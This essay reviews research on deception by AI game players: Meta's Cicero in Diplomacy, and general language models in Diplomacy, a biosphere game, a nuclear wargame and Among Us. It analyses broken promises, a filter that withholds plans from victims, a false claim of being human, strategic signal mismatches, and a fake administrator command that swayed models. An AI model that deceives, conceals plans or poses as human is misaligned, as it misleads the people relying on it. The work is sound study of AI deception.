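The actual threshold may vary during the game. Brown and colleagues increase λ in piKL when the outcome is uncertain, and multiply it by ten on the first turn. If they apply the same adjustments to the final choice, the required gain rises in proportion to λ.

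The second term also does not measure honesty. The imitation model predicts what people do after a given conversation, and Brown and colleagues don't say that they removed lies from its training data. If people who make a certain promise often break it, the model will give the betrayal a higher probability, and a smaller gain will be enough for Cicero to break its own promise.

Weighting the dialogue much more heavily would make Cicero more reliable, but also easier to exploit. In the earlier example, Russia's false thanks changed the convoy's predicted destination from Norway to Belgium. If Cicero followed such predictions closely, other players could make it carry out promises it had never made.

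Cicero also does not fully account for the harm of losing an ally's trust. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Its value function receives players' orders but not their messages, so it can learn that attacking a neighbour tends to lead to a war, but it cannot distinguish an attack that breaks a promise from one that doesn't.

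Cicero therefore resembles the Simple Deviator of Kramár and colleagues, which chose its moves as if it had made no agreements. Cicero does consider its conversations when choosing moves, but a modest gain can be enough to override them.

If Cicero planned to make the promised move when it sent the message but later changed its plan, it broke a commitment but did not lie. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that this excuse is too generous, because a person who honestly changes their mind would tell the people relying on them. The model that decides when Cicero writes takes the board and the conversation as input, but not Cicero's intent, so a change of plan does not by itself prompt a message. The engineers added a rule to contact players with whom Cicero initially planned to cooperate, but no rule to warn players it had decided to abandon. If Cicero regularly stays silent in such cases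 and benefits from the other player's false belief, its silence is deceptive in the behavioural sense.

In the league games, Cicero's "current plan" sometimes differed between conversations. To respond quickly, Cicero used a separate machine for each of the six other players and one more to update its orders. Brown and colleagues say that these machines worked independently and that a message could lag slightly behind conversations with other players. A message to England might therefore reflect a plan that Cicero had already changed after hearing from Germany.

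### Promises about later turns

Cicero's planner chooses moves only for the current turn, so when Cicero offers to help next turn, the planner has not calculated whether Cicero will choose to do so. Moves for later turns come from the model of human intents, which predicts what people would be likely to discuss, given the moves planned for the current turn. Brown and colleagues designed it this way to save time, and because the future position was too uncertain for careful planning to matter much.

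Suppose Cicero, as France, supports England this turn and promises to support it again next turn. Cicero has planned this turn's support, but it makes the promise because people in similar conversations tend to intend something like it. The filter for contradictions does not test the promise, because it checks messages only against Cicero's move this turn. The next turn, the planner starts again, and the promise can influence it only through the small weight given to dialogue.

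Such a promise is hard to classify as sincere or insincere. It matches the intent the language model received, but the planner has never compared it with the alternatives. Even if Cicero later breaks the promise, it was not hiding a plan to do so when it made it.

Statements about plans further ahead have even less support, because the intent ends at the next movement turn. In a test game with one of the researchers, Cicero discussed whether Italy should attack Turkey in the long term. If it promises an alliance for several years, the promise comes from the language model's knowledge of how people talk about alliances, without any planned moves to match.

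### What Cicero leaves unsaid

An agent that always announced its plans would warn the players it was about to attack. The team therefore added a value filter, which estimates how each candidate message would affect Cicero's expected score. The filter works as follows:

1. Cicero samples eight candidate messages.
2. For each one, it predicts how the recipient would move after reading it.
3. It calculates the expected score of its own planned move against that response.
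4. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it discards the three worst messages.
5. It chooses at random from the rest.

Suppose Cicero plans to attack Belgium, which France holds. A message announcing the attack would probably lead France to defend Belgium, so the filter would likely remove it. A question about Italy would not reveal the plan, so the filter could keep it. The team set the thresholds so the filter would apply about 15% of the time. In a test, human experts preferred the messages it kept to those it removed in 62% of the pairs where they had a preference.

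The value filter can also favour a false message. If one of the eight candidates falsely promises to leave Belgium alone, it may score highly because France would then leave Belgium undefended. The contradiction filter should reject such messages, but it misses some. If the false promise is among the five messages that survive the value filter, Cicero's chance of sending it rises from one in eight to one in five. The effect is limited because Cicero does not simply choose the highest-scoring message.

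This part of Cicero comes closest to intentional deception as Ward and colleagues define it. The filter rejects a message that reveals the attack because of how France would respond. If France were certain to leave Belgium undefended whatever Cicero wrote, the filter would have no basis for rejecting that message. Cicero therefore withholds the information to influence France's decision. Whether this deceives France depends on what France believes as a result.

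Goff told Vice that Cicero "learned on its own not to volunteer information", but would usually answer a direct question honestly. The first claim is misleading if it suggests that nobody designed this behaviour, since the engineers built a filter to stop Cicero from revealing harmful information. Goff also said that Cicero did better even when it openly admitted it was attacking, so it is less clear how much the filter helped.

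### What the human messages contributed

The language model's training data prepare it least for conversations with players Cicero is about to attack. People rarely announce an attack to the victim, and the intent model labels each message by what it implies. A false reassurance therefore gets a peaceful intent, and few messages to victims get a hostile one. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes produced intents unlike those in the training data. In those cases, the language model has few examples of honest messages to follow, but many of friendly messages from players in similar positions.

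Cicero also makes claims that intents do not control. An intent specifies moves but not the reasons for them, what another player has said, or anything about life outside the game. The language model learned to write about these things from people, so it can produce claims that are false for Cicero. To reduce this problem, the engineers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", but such a list can only catch wording that someone anticipated.

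Some of the friendliness came from human experts. Before Cicero wrote its first message of a game, the engineers inserted two expert-written messages into its conversation history as examples. In one, Austria calls an alliance with Turkey underrated and offers to help Turkey gain a centre. Brown and colleagues used these to improve the style of Cicero's opening messages, and say intents still controlled the content.

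The language model can also contradict itself by mistake. In an example from Meta (2022), Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to that move. An expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero found no case where the contradiction filter had blocked an inconsistency that would have helped Cicero. This suggests most of the contradictions were errors rather than useful lies, although five games are too few to rule out rare exceptions.

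Jonathan May, a researcher at the University of Southern California, takes a harsher view in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He says that Cicero's messages repeat things players have said before and are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That is too strong, because giving Cicero an intent made its messages noticeably more consistent with its plan. His criticism is more plausible for what Cicero says about later turns and for claims unrelated to moves.

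### Optimisation or imitation

Cicero breaks promises after a change of plan mainly because of optimisation. Even if the language model always described the current plan perfectly, Cicero could tell Italy that it would leave Venice alone, then change its plan and attack once Italy believed it. This is more likely because Cicero ignores the effect on later trust. The value filter also optimises, but the engineers deliberately built it to account for how the listener would respond.

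Human data is the main source of Cicero's unsupported promises about later turns, friendly messages that hide a hostile plan, and invented personal details. Binding the planner to its promises would not remove the invented details or stop the language model from contradicting the plan. Optimisation can still favour these errors when the value filter keeps a false message because it would help Cicero.

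Nobody rewarded Cicero for causing false beliefs, and it could not learn which lies worked through self-play because the copies exchanged no messages. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who suggests that training for expected score may have taught Cicero to make promises that lead to advantageous betrayals. Self-play could not have taught it this directly, but Gwern is right about the broader point that honesty is a property of the whole system, and parts that are honest on their own can combine to deceive.

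Cicero's intent when it sent a false promise would help to identify the cause. Suppose Cicero promised to support England. If the intent included that support, the planner chose a different move later. If the intent already included an attack on England, the language model wrote a false message and the filters failed to block it.

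## What Cicero said and did in play

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Lying is common in the game, but Brown and colleagues describe Cicero's play as "largely honest and helpful".

The players did not know that one of their opponents was a program. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the team revealed Cicero's identity only after the last game. The team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and expected people to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. In the league, nobody wrote anything during a game to suggest that they had noticed a program was playing.

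Mike Lewis, a member of the Cicero team, made a stronger claim about Cicero's honesty in a 2022 tweet. Park and colleagues write that, according to the team, Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" by attacking its allies, and they set out to show that this is false. But Park and colleagues added the words about attacking allies. In the tweet, the quoted phrase means only that Cicero's messages match its current plan. They also leave out the caveat about changes of mind that *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes. The tweet is therefore compatible with Cicero attacking an ally, but not with Cicero making a promise that contradicted its plan at the time.

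### Four exchanges from the transcripts

Park and colleagues searched the transcripts of Cicero's games and describe four exchanges in detail. Cicero could make a false statement because its language model contradicted its plan, because the plan changed later, or because the model used a phrase learned from human players that no plan covers. Park and colleagues quote only the messages, not the intents, so the explanations below are inferences from Cicero's design and the order of events.

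Playing as France, Cicero arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to protect England there. When it told Germany to go ahead, it added that "England thinks I'm supporting him", as quoted in *We need to talk about Cicero*. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have just changed its mind, because it made the arrangement with Germany before it made the promise to England.

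This order of events rules out a single change of plan, but not two. Cicero could have planned the attack, switched to supporting England, and switched back, so that each message was true when it was sent. *We need to talk about Cicero* concedes that this is technically possible but finds it absurd. It is less absurd for Cicero than for a person, because Cicero recomputed its plan after every message it sent or received. It exchanged 292 messages in an average game, and a league game had at most 16 turns with negotiation, so the plan could change about 18 times per turn on average.

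Still, a simpler explanation is that Cicero had planned all along to attack and the language model wrote a friendly promise anyway. The training data contained few honest messages to intended victims, and the filter meant to catch contradictions missed about a third of them in testing. A third possibility is that the promise was about how France would respond on the next turn, and the planner had not yet chosen moves for that turn. Of the four exchanges, this one is the best evidence of a promise that was false when Cicero made it.

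It is weaker evidence of premeditation, meaning that Cicero made the promise in order to leave England exposed. Only the value filter compares messages by their effect on the listener, and it could have favoured the false promise but not generated it. Whatever the reason for the promise, Cicero correctly described England's false belief in its last message to Germany, then attacked without correcting that belief.

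**The demilitarised zone.** In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. Because the agreement came first, a single change of plan is enough to explain the exchange. Park and colleagues also treat it as a betrayal rather than a promise that was false from the start. Such a promise usually covers several turns, but Cicero planned only the current one. *We need to talk about Cicero* cites a commenter who suggests that when Cicero promises to keep a province demilitarised, it may not be making a commitment at all, but only using the phrase that winning players tend to use in that position.

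**The attack on Russia.** As Austria, Cicero made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and later broke it. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria. The attack looks like another change of plan, but whether the answer was true is harder to judge. Cicero's planner does predict its neighbours' moves, so an expected Russian attack could have been the reason. But the intents passed to the language model do not include the reasons for moves, and the answer resembles what a human player might write after a stab. If the answer was true, either it was luck or the language model had picked up the same threat from the board.

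Cicero's servers once failed for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A change of plan cannot explain this reply, and no intent could have specified it. The language model's inputs include the time since the last message, so it may have responded to the gap with the kind of excuse that people give. The reply may have helped Cicero by making it seem more human, as Park and colleagues suggest, but Cicero cannot have learned from experience that such excuses help, because the copies it trained against exchanged no messages. The excuse also supported the false belief that Cicero was human, which the team had chosen not to correct until the research was over.

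Cicero's claim about a girlfriend is the plainest falsehood of the four and probably the least strategic. The human examples Cicero learned from explain it almost entirely, and they probably contributed to the promise to England too. The other two betrayals can be explained by a planner that was free to drop an agreement whenever another move scored better.

There is little evidence for Park and colleagues' further claim that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game with the North Sea and the demilitarised zone, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In each game, three of the seven copies could communicate, either in ordinary language, in messages restricted to game actions, or with random messages from old games. Playing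 France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, and Cicero was France in the game that Park and colleagues describe. The most useful kind of communication added only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. People may react to promises more than copies of Cicero do, but the size of Cicero's win is not evidence that its lies produced it.

### Counting broken commitments

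To measure how often Cicero misled people, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game, and told them in advance that they would face an AI. Each game had about 14 turns with ten minutes of negotiation, and the players and Cicero together wrote 27,665 messages.

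Cicero won 20 of the games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win.

To compare what players said with what they did, the researchers needed to extract moves from ordinary English. They had annotators translate 8,878 pieces of conversation from earlier human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. They then trained a parser to do the same for new messages. If Germany writes that it will move to Sweden, or accepts England's proposal that it do so, the program records a commitment and checks for that move in the orders Germany submits at the end of the turn. If the move is missing, the program counts a broken commitment.

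The count includes honest changes of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues regard even these as deception if the player does not announce them, because the listener may act on the outdated promise.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| A person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
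| A person to a person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke them to each other. But Cicero wrote about 205 messages per seat in each game, while people wrote about 107. Per seat, Cicero broke an average of 1.3 commitments per game and people broke 1.4. A rate per promise would be more informative than either figure, since many messages contain no promise. About half of the annotated pieces of conversation did not mention any intended move.

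The detector also makes mistakes. Expert players judged 28 of 4,792 messages to be lies. The detector flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were lies, was 0.51, and its recall, the share of lies that it caught, was 0.71.

These errors matter because broken commitments are so rare. The detector wrongly flagged 19 of the 4,764 messages that the experts considered honest, or 0.4%. A player who kept every commitment would therefore appear to break one in about 0.4% of messages, which is more than half of Cicero's measured rate towards people. Correcting for both kinds of error gives about 0.5% for Cicero and 1.6% for people talking to each other, which widens the gap. This correction assumes the detector is equally accurate for both, which may not be true. The parser sometimes invented a move when a player accepted a proposal with a short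 reply such as "Sure", and people and Cicero may not use such replies equally often.

### What the detector misses

The detector can catch only lies about moves, but many lies in Diplomacy are about relationships. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human playing Italy. Italy agreed enthusiastically and offered to work together against Austria, but did not mean it. The detector missed the lie because Italy had not named a move. It also considers only one previous message, so it misses agreements that players reach over a longer conversation.

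The detector would probably have missed most of Park and colleagues' cases as well. Cicero's claim about a girlfriend had nothing to do with moves. The agreement with Russia was about their relationship, and if Cicero broke it on a later turn, the detector would not have compared that move with the agreement. The same goes for the demilitarised zone. The promise to England is closest to what the detector was built for, but it depended on someone entering the North Sea, and conditional promises are among those the parser gets wrong. A low rate of broken commitments is therefore good evidence that Cicero usually made the moves it had just announced, but much weaker evidence about its alliances, longer-term promises and claims about itself.

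### How often people lie, and how often they suspect it

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, studied how often people lie on purpose by having Diplomacy players label each message they sent as truthful or not, and each message they received as believable or not. The players labelled about 5% of their sent messages as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same method with a somewhat broader definition of a lie, and people labelled 318 of their 7,395 messages (4.3%) as lies.

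Most of the lies people told were aimed at Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that, of all the messages people sent, 3.7% were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. People lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

Cicero can't provide such labels, so the nearest equivalent is a message that contradicts its intent. Fewer than 1% of Cicero's league messages did this, by the rough estimate in the last section. The estimate rests on few cases and covers only moves in the current turn, but it suggests that Cicero lied about its next move less often than people lie in general.

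People also break promises that they meant to keep. One person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. Experts reviewed the messages that people had sent in four games and judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had labelled 13 of those as honest. The senders had labelled 75 messages as lies, and the experts agreed about only three. Deliberate lies and visibly broken promises therefore barely overlap. People break more promises than Cicero does, but that alone does not show that they set out to deceive more often, and the senders' labels are better evidence of intent.

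Players, however, judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they got from other people. In a survey after the games, players agreed in 45% of responses that human players communicated transparently, and in 17% that the AI players did.

These judgements are a poor guide to who was lying. When people wrote to each other, senders labelled 45 messages as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five messages were in both groups. Recipients thus caught 11% of the lies, hardly better than chance. Their suspicion of Cicero probably had other causes. They knew that an AI was playing, and they became better at recognising it as the game went on. Cicero's messages also did not always make sense. *Study Questions AI's Communication Prowess*, a blog post about the research, quotes the researchers as calling what Cicero says "nonsense" that doesn't match what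 it is doing. The researchers' own counts do not support the claimed mismatch for moves in the current turn, but a player may well take a confused message for a lie.

### An expert liar, or more honest than people?

Park and colleagues call Cicero "an expert liar", and Park told Courthouse News that it had become "a master of deception". Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. The evidence for these two conclusions is compatible, although the conclusions seem to conflict.

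Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league. If it broke commitments there as often as it did towards people in the later games, the transcripts contain about 40 detectable cases, or one per game. At the human rate of 1.5%, the same number of messages would contain about 80. Park and colleagues found broken promises in Cicero's messages but did not search the human players' messages in the same way. Their examples therefore show that Cicero misled people despite its developers' efforts to prevent it, but not that it did so more than its opponents.

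There is also evidence against the skill that the word "expert" implies. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and counted a player as persuaded if they later gave a suggested order that was not in their plan. People took up 21.1% of suggestions from other people but 10.9% of Cicero's. These players knew they might be talking to an AI, so Cicero may have been more convincing in the league.

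A low rate of false statements doesn't make Cicero harmless, since an agent can save its betrayals for when it gains most from them, as the Learned Deviator did. One false promise to England just before an attack can matter more than a hundred accurate messages about routine moves. Park and colleagues define deception as systematic, so it matters whether Cicero's false statements were concentrated where a listener's trust was most valuable to it. Cicero's value function could help to estimate, for each promise, how much Cicero stood to gain if the listener relied on it and Cicero did something else. Neither study compares these gains between kept and broken promises. Much higher gains for the broken promises would support Park and colleagues' reading, while similar gains would make carelessness the better explanation.

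The team's public replies on honesty came before Park and colleagues' survey, so they do not address its examples. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, a team member using the MetaAI_Official account wrote that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Brown and colleagues had also acknowledged in their paper that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. *We need to talk about Cicero* overlooks this admission when it claims that the paper mentioned no misbehaviour, though the admission is brief and includes no count or example.

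Andrew Goff's description of Cicero's lies as accidents fits its remark about a girlfriend well, and may fit its promise to England. It does not fit the broken agreement on a demilitarised zone or the attack on Russia if, as seems likely, Cicero's planner dropped those agreements because it predicted a higher score without them.

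## Language models that deceive in games they were not trained on

Cicero learned Diplomacy from human games and from playing against itself, so its false promises could have come from either. By contrast, developers train general language models, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini, to predict text, follow instructions and solve problems, not to win a particular social game. If a general model misleads other players when given only the rules, training on the game is not necessary for deception.

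Three other causes would still be possible. The model may have learned from examples of deception in its training text. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for winning human approval, as it did with the robot hand. The deception may also come from the prompt, which sets the model's goal and sometimes its character. The first cause is hard to rule out because, even if nobody trained a model to play Diplomacy, its training text probably includes people's advice on how to play.

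The most informative games for studying this kind of deception don't give any player a role that requires lying. A model can compete honestly in these games, so an assigned role can't explain its false statements.

### Promises in Diplomacy

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general language models play Diplomacy, including its negotiations, without further training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and gives the model a private diary. In the benchmark games, the model under test played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by the game year 1925. The researchers kept instructions in the prompt to a minimum to avoid biasing the models' behaviour.

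They then checked the promises of four models in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises in France's messages, and kept only the one it was most confident about if there were several. A second copy compared each promise with the orders France gave next. It counted a promise as broken if France violated it directly or indirectly, or failed to act on it.

| Share of promises broken | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
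|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

Overall, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini-2.5-Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Cicero's rate of 0.76% towards people is a share of all messages, including those that contain no promise, so it is not comparable with these figures.

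Duffy and colleagues think the models may have understood the strategic disadvantages of keeping each promise, since they kept the promises that restricted them least. But incompetence would produce a similar pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, and early in the project 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were to hold position. Supporting an ally requires an order that names the right unit and destination. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders, and the software replaced an order with a hold if the model could not correct it. Rejected orders are too rare to explain why the models broke about 70% of their promises of support, but a model that loses track of what it agreed to would also fail most often at the promises that require precise action.

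Promises not to attack are more informative, because a player usually has to act to break them. Kimi-K2 broke about half of these promises, compared with a fifth for Gemini-2.5-Flash. But Kimi-K2 may have been ignoring its promises and attacking whichever neighbours it could reach, as the Simple Deviator of Kramár and colleagues did. One could test this by comparing how often a model attacks neighbours it promised not to attack with how often it attacks similar neighbours it promised nothing. If the rates are equal, its promises don't affect its moves, but if it attacks more often after a promise, it is probably exploiting the trust that the promise created.

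The scoring is somewhat uncertain. When the researchers ran GPT-4o as three judges with different amounts of randomness, the judges agreed on 84% of 50 messages. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.5. Because all three judges were the same model, they could also make the same mistakes.

It is also unclear whether breaking promises helped. Of the four models whose promises Duffy and colleagues checked, Kimi-K2 broke the most, and only OpenAI's o3, which was not among the four, had a higher score in the benchmark. The two scored nearly the same in games with messages, but o3 did significantly better in games without them. This fits Duffy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies.

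In a separate experiment, the researchers did tell models to lie. The model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small, using a method the researchers chose. Lies improved Turkey's relationship with another power 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command, supplied by the researchers, worked 31% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had little success. This is evidence that deception can work on a language model, but not that models choose to deceive unprompted.

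### Threats that agents did not carry out

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of permission to lie. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5-mini, managed industry and armies that used up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. Otherwise, agents could win together by surviving for 40 turns, or one agent could win alone by eliminating the rest. Each agent had about five neighbours whom it could attack. In most versions of the game, each agent told its neighbours every turn whom it would attack next, if anyone. In some runs, the prompt also included permission to lie.

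The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did on the following turn. The share of declarations that did not match the action was 44% when the agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they had permission.

They distinguished three kinds of mismatch:

- **Bluff:** the agent announced an attack and then attacked nobody.
- **Diversion:** it announced an attack on one neighbour and attacked another. This doubled with permission, from 17% to 34% of declarations.
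- **Backstab:** it announced that it would not attack, and then did. This made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations, with or without permission.

These figures imply that bluffs made up roughly a quarter of declarations without permission and slightly more with it.

Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, although some are probably changes of plan. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military blocks than the target. Suppose an agent with 8 blocks announces an attack on a neighbour with 5, then calls it off because the neighbour has 9 by the next turn. The researchers would record a bluff, even if the agent meant what it announced. Likewise, they would record an agent that switches to a weaker target as creating a diversion.

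The agents are less likely to have simply forgotten their declarations, because each saw its own previous declaration when it made its next decision. Changes of plan alone are also hard to square with the difference between the two conditions. An agent may change its plan because a neighbour arms itself, but that can happen whether or not the prompt permits lying, and mismatches were 21 percentage points higher when it did. The increase is therefore better evidence of deception than the 44%, but it is evidence of deception that the prompt encouraged.

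We can't tell how much of the 44% was deliberate. Researchers could ask agents privately, at the time of each declaration, what they plan to do. They could also vary how much an agent can gain from a false declaration, since deliberate deception might rise with the gain, while changes of plan have no particular reason to. Bhandary and colleagues cite Taylor and Bergen (2025), who found that language models in simple games misrepresented their intended actions when it was advantageous.

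The scarcity of backstabs is also notable, because a false promise of peace might seem the most useful lie in this game, since it gives the victim a reason not to arm. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents may have avoided backstabbing because of the risk of retaliation, perhaps drawing on game theory learned during training. But if agents rarely promised peace, they had few opportunities to backstab. The share of peaceful declarations that were false would be a better measure than backstabs as a share of all declarations.

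In some runs, agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been. This made backstabs even rarer but left the overall rate of mismatches about the same. Reputation may have deterred only the most serious kind of betrayal, or the agents may have been unable to predict their own attacks well enough to protect their reputations.

### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a wargame that deals better with the problem of changed plans. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

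Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a private action and a public signal stating what it would do. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Payne gave each of the 30 options a value between −95 and 1000, which the models did not see. He counted a signal as matched if the action's value was within 50 points of the signal's value.

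| | Matched the signal | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The models chose the signal and the action in the same phase, with the same information. A mismatch between the two therefore can't be a response to something that happened after the signal was chosen, as it can in Diplomacy or the biosphere game.

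It is less clear that these signals could deceive anyone. According to Payne's description of a turn, each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the other's action. But elsewhere he writes that players had to decide whether to trust signals before seeing what the other side did. If the first description is right, a false signal came too late to mislead the opponent about the move it referred to and could only influence what the opponent expected later.

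Payne argues that Claude exploited this longer-term effect by being reliable when the stakes were low and deceptive when they were high. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time below 200 points. Between 200 and 500 points, its actions matched its signals 27% of the time and went further than it had signaled 70% of the time.

The scale exaggerates this contrast. The conventional options are close together, so a model that signals limited sanctions (20 points) and then orders artillery and air strikes (60 points) counts as matching its signal. Most nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal counts as a mismatch. Payne also appears to have grouped the turns by how aggressive the action was, which would put actions that overshot their signals in the higher groups. Claude may still have behaved as he describes, but it would be fairer to count the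 steps on the ladder between signal and action, and to group the turns by signal.

Payne's most dramatic example includes an escalation that GPT-5.2 did not choose. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear strike on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, it signalled an expanded nuclear campaign (725 points) and chose that same action. The simulation, which sometimes escalates nuclear actions at random to imitate accidents, raised it to strategic nuclear war (1000 points). Payne's summary lists the escalated result as GPT-5.2's action.

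The misleading signal in this sequence was the empty threat on turn 18. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and predicted an all-out conventional attack instead of a nuclear one. GPT-5.2's earlier signals therefore probably contributed to Gemini's false belief. But in the parts of its private rationale for turn 19 that Payne quotes, GPT-5.2 discusses the deadline and a nuclear move it expected from Gemini, not the chance to catch Gemini unprepared. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation on purpose.

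If the match rates in the table also use actions after accidents, they overstate how often models deliberately went further than they signalled. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, although each nuclear-level action had only a 5% to 15% chance of causing one.

There is also no sign that mismatches helped models win. Gemini, whose signals were the least reliable, won 4 of 12 games excluding self-play, while GPT-5.2 won 6 and Claude won 8. Three models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction.

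### When the rules require lying

In hidden-role games, a model's lies are much weaker evidence about its inclinations, because some roles require deception. These games mainly measure how well a model deceives and what methods it uses. Among Us, for example, resembles Werewolf, except that players also move around a map. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing a set of tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors secretly kill crewmates, and win once there are as many impostors as crewmates left. When someone finds a body, the survivors meet to discuss it and vote on whom to eject.

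An early study, *AMONGAGENTS* (2024), introduced a text version of *Among Us* and found that language models understood the rules but needed better strategies for deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built another text version and rated models by "Deception Elo". Elo ratings come from chess, where a player gains points by winning, and more for beating a stronger opponent. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91%. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports that the ratings showed models built for reasoning were often better at producing deception than at detecting it.

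A rating of this kind can't show whether a model is unwilling to lie or lies badly, since either would make it lose as an impostor. Better results as an impostor may also partly reflect an easier role. Impostors won more often than crewmates in Milkowski and Weninger's own games, and the researchers point out that concealment is simpler than finishing the tasks and organising an accurate vote.

Milkowski and Weninger studied what impostors say. They ran 1,100 games with four to eight or so players, all using Llama 3.2. The prompt told each player its role, its objectives and the rules. Another model, Gemini, then sorted deceptive statements into three categories:

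- **Falsification:** a false statement, such as an impostor's claim to have been in one room after killing someone in another.
- **Concealment:** leaving out a relevant fact, such as a killing nearby.
- **Equivocation:** vague language that misleads while remaining technically true.

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the statements in this analysis, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Gemini could not classify the rest. On a sample of 50 statements, its labels matched human labels 86% of the time, while two human coders agreed 73% of the time.

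The researchers conclude that the impostors preferred ambiguity to outright lies. They suggest that safety training discourages false statements but does little to discourage vague ones. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and did not compare it with a version that had less safety training.

Another, simpler explanation is that Llama 3.2 rarely made factual claims, so it had few opportunities to state a falsehood. About 98% of impostors' statements were directives, such as suggestions about where to look next. Only 1.7% were factual claims, compared with 0.5% for crewmates. These percentages are uncertain because Gemini gave the same label in all three runs for only 40.9% of the statements.

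Gemini also found equivocation among crewmates, who had no killings to hide, so some of the vagueness is probably just how the model talks. Measuring deception would require knowing how much vaguer a player is as an impostor than as a crewmate in the same kind of meeting.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also tend to have more meetings and so more talk, and equivocation rose almost as strongly with the amount of ordinary directive speech as with the number of ejections. None of the categories predicted who won. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024, so newer models may play quite differently.

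Text-only games also leave out deception through movement. *Lies We Can See* (2026) puts agents that process both images and text into a three-dimensional version of Among Us, where they can mislead others through actions as well as words. For instance, an impostor could stand beside a task and pretend to work on it, and counting false statements would not detect this.

### Is the model playing a part?

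Language models can write dialogue for a villain without planning to deceive anyone themselves. A model that plays a national leader may therefore be producing what such a character would say. Other players can still believe the lie, but in that case it probably comes from human examples and the prompt rather than from an incentive in the game.

Payne's study shows why the objection is serious. His prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and cunning, with an "intuitive with bravado" decision style. When Gemini played this leader, it referred to that style by name and wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne treats such remarks as evidence of strategic self-awareness, but Gemini was partly repeating its instructions.

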